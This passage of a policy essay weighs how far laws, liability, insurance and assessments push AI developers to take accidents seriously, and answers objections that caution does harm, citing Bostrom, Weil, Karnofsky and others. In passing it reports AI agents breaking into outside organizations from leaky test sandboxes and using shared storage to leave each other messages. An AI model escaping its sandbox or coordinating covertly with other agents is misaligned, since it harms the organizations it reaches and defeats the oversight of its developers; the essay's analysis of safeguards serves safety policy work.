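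### What outside rules make developers do

The main outside pressures differ a great deal in how far they bind a company.

| Pressure | What it makes a developer do | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report the gravest incidents to the state, and protect certain employees who raise concerns | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| EU Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models, and report serious incidents | Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to comply with binding EU law |
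| White House accord | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | No |
| Negligence law | Pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented | Yes, if a victim sues and wins |
| Strict liability | Pay for harm from abnormally dangerous work, however careful it was | Yes for some activities, such as blasting, but only a proposal for frontier AI |
| Insurance | Meet the insurer's conditions, or bear the losses itself | Only if the developer buys a policy |

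Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before any law required them, so the main change from these laws is that SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework. But the company still writes the framework, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company about to sell shares at such prices. A public finding that it broke the law would probably worry the company more.

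The reporting duty is also narrow. Most incidents that companies must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, probably fell outside most of the categories. The EU's rules center on models that a company puts on the market, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage in July. Both sets of rules therefore suit accidents after release better than accidents in a company's own tests.

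The White House deadlines apply to the company itself, so they may be more useful here. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to them. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the one for minimum standards for internal controls, so the companies will have to hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

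A lot depends on what the auditors may look at. Anthropic already promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its policy, but the review covers procedures and not results, so auditors could confirm that the right people signed a risk report without checking whether its conclusion was true. Anthropic also promises a fuller outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for speeding up AI research. Anthropic declared in November that it had met this threshold, so its next report may well need that fuller review.

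### Making companies pay

Someone who sues an AI developer today usually has to prove negligence. Weil illustrates the limits of this standard with the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI company took the standard precautions, but probably not whether it should have built the system at all.

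Under strict liability, a company would pay for an accident whether or not it had been careful. Courts already apply this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Weil thinks it should also apply to frontier AI because nobody knows how to make it safe, so following best practice may not be enough.

Critics reply that everyone could see the danger of dynamite when judges made the rule, whereas experts still disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. They also consider it unfair to punish a developer that took every reasonable precaution. Some prefer to keep the negligence standard but make the company prove that it was careful.

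For accidents inside AI companies, the critics' alternative looks fairly good. The company has the logs and knows who saw which alarm, so it makes sense for the company to bear the burden of proof. People also know what careful work looks like in many of these cases. For example, a hacking test should not share a login with everything else on the network. Weil's argument is stronger when nobody knows what adequate care would be, such as when a company has to decide whether a model has hidden goals.

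Neither rule deals with a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Weil proposes making companies pay extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a company worth $300 billion runs a risk of a $2 trillion disaster. If 1,000 smaller accidents happen for every disaster, a court could charge $2 billion for each, and the company would have paid for the whole risk in advance. If only ten happen, the charge would be $200 billion each, and the second would bankrupt the company. If only five happen, the first charge would be $400 billion, more than the company is worth. Courts would also have to estimate how likely the disaster was, which nobody can yet do reliably.

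This proposal would make secrecy worse. A company that disclosed a minor accident would give a court the evidence for an enormous penalty, and many of these accidents would stay hidden if the company said nothing. Courts or lawmakers could partly solve this by reducing the extra damages for companies that report accidents promptly. Weil also acknowledges that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that liability gives them little reason to pay for safety research that benefits everyone.

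Insurers could charge careful companies lower premiums and inspect companies before agreeing to cover them. Weil notes that insurers would need better ways to test models before they could set prices. Some insurers want to avoid the risk instead. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that several had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. An AI company without insurance has to pay for its own accidents, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent the ones it could afford to pay for. However, it also has no insurer with a financial reason to inspect it.

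## Could giving accidents more weight do harm?

Caution can also do harm, and some of that harm could exceed the harm from the accidents it prevents. Most of the arguments for this view are objections to letting an assessment delay or stop work. Someone can accept all of them and still want companies to look for hazards first, since listing the ways an AI could get out of a sandbox delays very little. Two other arguments, one about dangerous tests and one about paperwork, are partly objections to assessment itself.

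### People die while they wait

If advanced AI will cure diseases, delaying it will lead to more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

Bostrom's model counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. A launch with a chance x of killing everyone therefore gives them (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 if x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, x would have to be below 33 percent.

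Those figures compare launching now with never launching. In a more realistic version, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula implies that they should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400). If safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). The waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depend heavily on the risk at the start:

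| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

When safety research is very slow, people in this model should immediately accept even a 50 percent chance of extinction, because too many of them would die while waiting for the risk to fall. But this result is fragile, because they should wait 29 years if they care 3 percent less about each further year of the future.

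The model also overestimates the harm of short delays. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. With the actual death rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the same formula recommends launching when the risk reaches about 6 percent, not 19 percent. People who started at 20 percent would wait roughly a decade instead of eight months.

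The biggest omission is future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves for later work. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the only downside of a year's delay is the chance of extinction from other causes that year. Suppose that chance is 0.1 percent, and the risk from AI again starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth with each year of delay. That person would wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI was just under 1 percent.

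Bostrom's reasoning is about when to launch superintelligence, but it can also be applied to short pauses like those of 2026, which lasted days or weeks. If a two-week pause postponed the end of all deaths by two weeks, about 2.4 million people would die in the meantime. That is 0.03 percent of humanity, so the pause would still be worth it for people alive today if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points. A pause at one company probably delays AI by much less than the length of the pause, because the company's rivals keep working.

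Bostrom advises moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before deploying it, because researchers would learn most once they could study the real system. But in his model all the danger comes from deployment, so nobody has an accident while studying superintelligence in the lab. That is hard to believe after the summer of 2026. Bostrom's plan needs much better sandboxes and monitoring than OpenAI had in July, so it is partly an argument for taking accidents more seriously.

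Whether a delay is justified depends on how high the risk is and how much the delay would reduce it, since time alone doesn't make anything safer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about OpenAI's August pause. According to The Next Web, she argued that a lab should get the time it needs to meet a safety bar rather than a fixed delay.

### Handing the lead to someone worse

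A careful company that slows down may let a careless one get ahead. This is a good reason to keep going only if the rivals are unwilling to slow down too, they really are more dangerous, and the careful company can do some good by staying ahead.

Anthropic relied on this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy that contained the promise, defends the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

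Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm others into acting. In May 2025, Anthropic added protections to a model because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model posed little risk of helping novices build chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work while the evidence was this unclear might seem to be raising a false alarm. Williams and Freund, by contrast, think a pause would have been a credible signal that might have pushed others to act.

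An example with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose a careful company has a 60 percent chance of finishing first, and a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Its rival has a 10 percent chance of causing one if it finishes first instead. The overall risk is 7 percent. If a long slowdown reduces the careful company's chance of finishing first to 40 percent, the company has to cut its own risk below 2.5 percent for the slowdown to lower the overall risk. If a short pause reduces that chance only to 58 percent, cutting its own risk below about 4.8 percent is enough.

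So this is a fairly good argument against one company stopping for a year, but a poor one against closing a sandbox or pausing for two weeks. Bostrom thinks one of the more attractive kinds of pause is for the leading company to use some of its lead to take precautions, because the pause ends naturally when a rival catches up. He also notes that the leading companies are at most a few months apart, so none has much lead to use.

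The company making the argument is judging its own character. If two companies each believe that the other is the careless one, both will race, and at least one of them is wrong. Outsiders could help by checking which company is safer, and by watching whether rivals speed up or pause too when one company pauses. The pauses of 2026 should provide some evidence of how rivals respond.

### Lessons that come only from use

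Developers cannot foresee every failure while a system is still in the laboratory. If early failures are small and correctable, developers learn from the system's use how to make later ones safe, and they lose those lessons if they hold it back.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed very accurate when Epic checked it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

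Bostrom has a related worry about long pauses. If computers and algorithms keep improving while nobody builds new models, AI ability could jump suddenly when the pause ends, and people would have had no practice living with models of intermediate ability.

The sepsis case supports the claim that laboratories miss problems. But patients were harmed, and developers could have learned much the same thing from a trial in which doctors did not yet rely on the tool. Learning from use also depends on people noticing a failure in time to undo it, and Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August.

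Another objection is that the lessons may not apply to the systems that matter most. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on superintelligence. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much less capable system, so it may not lead them to act against superintelligence. People might not even recognize that AI was involved. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* gives the example of a pandemic that somebody started with AI's help. Scientists still haven't determined where COVID-19 or the 1918 flu came from, and showing that an AI model had helped start a pandemic would be even harder.

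This is probably right about the very worst accidents but too pessimistic about others. Developers learned from the attack on Hugging Face that agents will use shared storage to leave each other messages, and there is no reason to think that more capable agents would be worse at doing so.

OpenAI could have learned the same lesson with less harm from what one of its teams saw in May. The value of learning from failure is therefore a good reason to investigate near misses and tell other companies about them, but it does little to justify leaving a known hazard in place, especially in an internal test the public doesn't know about.

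### Should society prepare instead?

Some people think it is a mistake to concentrate on developers' care. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them, the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so other defenses have to work even when a developer has been careless.

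Developers' safeguards are unreliable. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that some developers release models without any, and that users can cheaply remove them from other models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out the downsides of strong government restrictions on AI and looks for ways to improve resilience without them. Too much caution can also keep a safer product off the market. Kapoor and colleagues mention public resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

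The accidents of 2026 partly support the resilience view, since the defenses at PyPI and Hugging Face worked fairly well. But some of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. A company that hosts software for millions of programmers can probably defend itself better than most.

Cost matters too. Suppose a developer could secure its sandbox for $1 million, while 10,000 firms would each have to spend $20,000 to keep its agents out, or $200 million in total. Securing the sandbox would be 200 times cheaper, and the company that created the hazard would pay for it. But the firms' spending would also protect them against criminals and against agents from every other developer, including developers that ignore advice about sandboxes.

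So most people should want both adaptation and controls on developers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation as a complement to those controls. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defenses, and they accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. How to divide the effort depends on which spending prevents more harm. That changes with the size of the accident, because a hospital with good backups can recover from a computer attack, but resilience can't help after extinction.

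Resilience also depends on developers assessing and reporting hazards. A firm can't prepare for a new kind of attack if only an AI company has seen it and keeps it secret.

### Could safety work make the eventual accident worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, make a strange argument against precautions. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The friend should refuse, because the chalk wouldn't prevent the fall but would help her climb from a height where falling might break a bone to one where it could kill her.

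The argument about AI has four premises:

- AI will certainly fail at some point. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Safety work increases how powerful we should expect AI to be by then.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

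It follows that people should not do safety work. Cappelen and colleagues treat this conclusion as a puzzle and ask which premise a defender of safety work would give up.

An optimist would deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Those who make the argument reply that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which doing damage does not. Even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, a temporary lapse would eventually let a disaster through, and later lapses would be worse. They give similar replies to people who hope to limit the damage from a failure, but accept that the argument doesn't apply to some measures. In their climbing analogy, handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher but would also let her slow her fall.

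The premise about power and harm looks weakest, because it implies that the first failure determines everything that follows. Unlike a climber who falls, AI developers may repair the system and carry on.

Suppose a failure in the first year would do one unit of harm, and that the harm a failure would do grows by 20 percent a year. Safety work cuts the chance of a failure each year from 50 percent to 25 percent. If the first failure ends AI development, safety work doubles the expected harm, from 1.25 units to 2.5. If development continues after every failure, safety work halves the expected harm over ten years, from about 13 units to 6.5.

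Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village means the first successful attack will be bigger, but saving it is obviously right. They reply that with AI, nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and an early one might prompt safety measures that prevent them. But if safety measures can prevent a disaster after an early failure, it is unclear why they couldn't do so before one. The argument seems to work only if people respond to the first disaster by giving up powerful AI, which they might do after 10,000 deaths. After the far smaller accidents of 2026, companies paused for a few weeks and then resumed.

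Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't count against stopping, so it is a poor reason to keep an assessment from halting a training run. A reader commenting online on Cappelen and colleagues objected that the main safety measure people propose is to pause or halt development, which is more like asking the climber to come down. The argument is strongest against safeguards that lead a company to do things it would otherwise consider too risky, such as running a stronger agent because a monitor is in place. A company worried about this effect should watch whether each new safeguard leads it to train or use more powerful models sooner.

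### Is it more dangerous not to look?

Tests for dangerous abilities caused the worst accidents of 2026, so a company that wants fewer accidents might run fewer tests and learn less about its models. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August because the model had performed strongly in internal tests. Without those tests, the company might have kept using a model with Critical hacking ability under ordinary safeguards.

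A test is worth running if what the company learns is worth more than the expected cost of an accident during the test. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model would do $1 billion of harm after release, and that a $50 million safeguard would prevent it. A company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous should always buy the safeguard. With a perfectly accurate test, it would need the safeguard only one time in ten, and would save $45 million on average. If the test has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion accident, the expected cost is $10 million, so the company should still run it.

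The company should also spend $1 million on a better sandbox if this reduces the chance of an accident to 0.1 percent, because the expected cost of accidents then falls by $9 million. The best reply to the argument is that a company rarely has to choose between a dangerous test and no test, since it can usually run the same test more safely.

The test has no benefit if the company would release the model without the safeguard whatever the result, but it still has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident. Bostrom also stresses that a test is useful only if people let the result affect their decision. Anyone who defends hazardous tests by saying that companies need the information should therefore want the results to be able to stop a release.

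Real tests are much less accurate than this one. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80 percent risk would pass three independent tests less than 1 percent of the time, but one with a 20 percent risk would pass all three about half the time. Tests like these usually catch extremely dangerous systems but often fail to distinguish a fairly dangerous system from a safe one.

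Safer tests can also be less informative, because a sandbox sealed off from the internet is less realistic. Developers could measure this loss by testing an older model in the sealed sandbox and comparing the results with its known behavior on the internet. If the results are similar, developers have little excuse for leaving the connection open.

### When assessment becomes paperwork

Formal assessments can reassure people without protecting anyone. Critics of safety cases expect reviewers to approve whatever the company wants. Karnofsky, drawing on his experience working inside Anthropic, worries instead that strict rules can make well-meaning people do worse safety work. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose. The work of complying also often falls on the people who care most about safety, who may have something more important to do.

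Anthropic's old policy, for example, led staff to concentrate on a few security measures to stop thieves from copying its models, such as limits on how much data can leave the network. Karnofsky thinks these were reasonable, but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many more threats. Bostrom expects badly designed regulation to have similar effects across the industry, adding costs and box-ticking while the real risks stay the same.

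Karnofsky's more serious complaint is that binding rules can distort the assessment itself. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models had not crossed them, though Karnofsky doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund describe the same perverse incentive, which gives staff more reason not to find a bad result as its consequences for the company get worse.

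But Karnofsky also gives evidence that formal assessment helps. To write a report on Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse, staff had to gather information from all over the company, and they came to understand their biggest weaknesses much better. Later, when someone proposed loosening a protection, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next report. Karnofsky also believes that the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with such weapons, because it got many busy departments to work on the same problem.

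Anthropic dealt with the distortion by removing the automatic pause. Its staff can now report a high risk without stopping the company, which probably makes it easier to be honest, but the company can also carry on despite the reported risk.

Another way to reduce the pressure is to choose carefully which findings trigger an automatic stop. A leaky sandbox is easy to confirm and takes only days to fix. A finding that a model could double the pace of AI research is harder to confirm, and the company could lose its lead by acting on it. Staff will be far more tempted to understate that finding, so an automatic stop works better for sandbox leaks than for forecasts about research. It would help if people whose jobs don't depend on the result assessed the harder questions.

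Outsiders can also check whether a company's assessments are just paperwork by asking which decisions they have changed. If a company has written 50 assessments and never changed a plan because of one, it is more likely that nobody with the power to change the plans was reading the assessments than that the projects were unusually safe.
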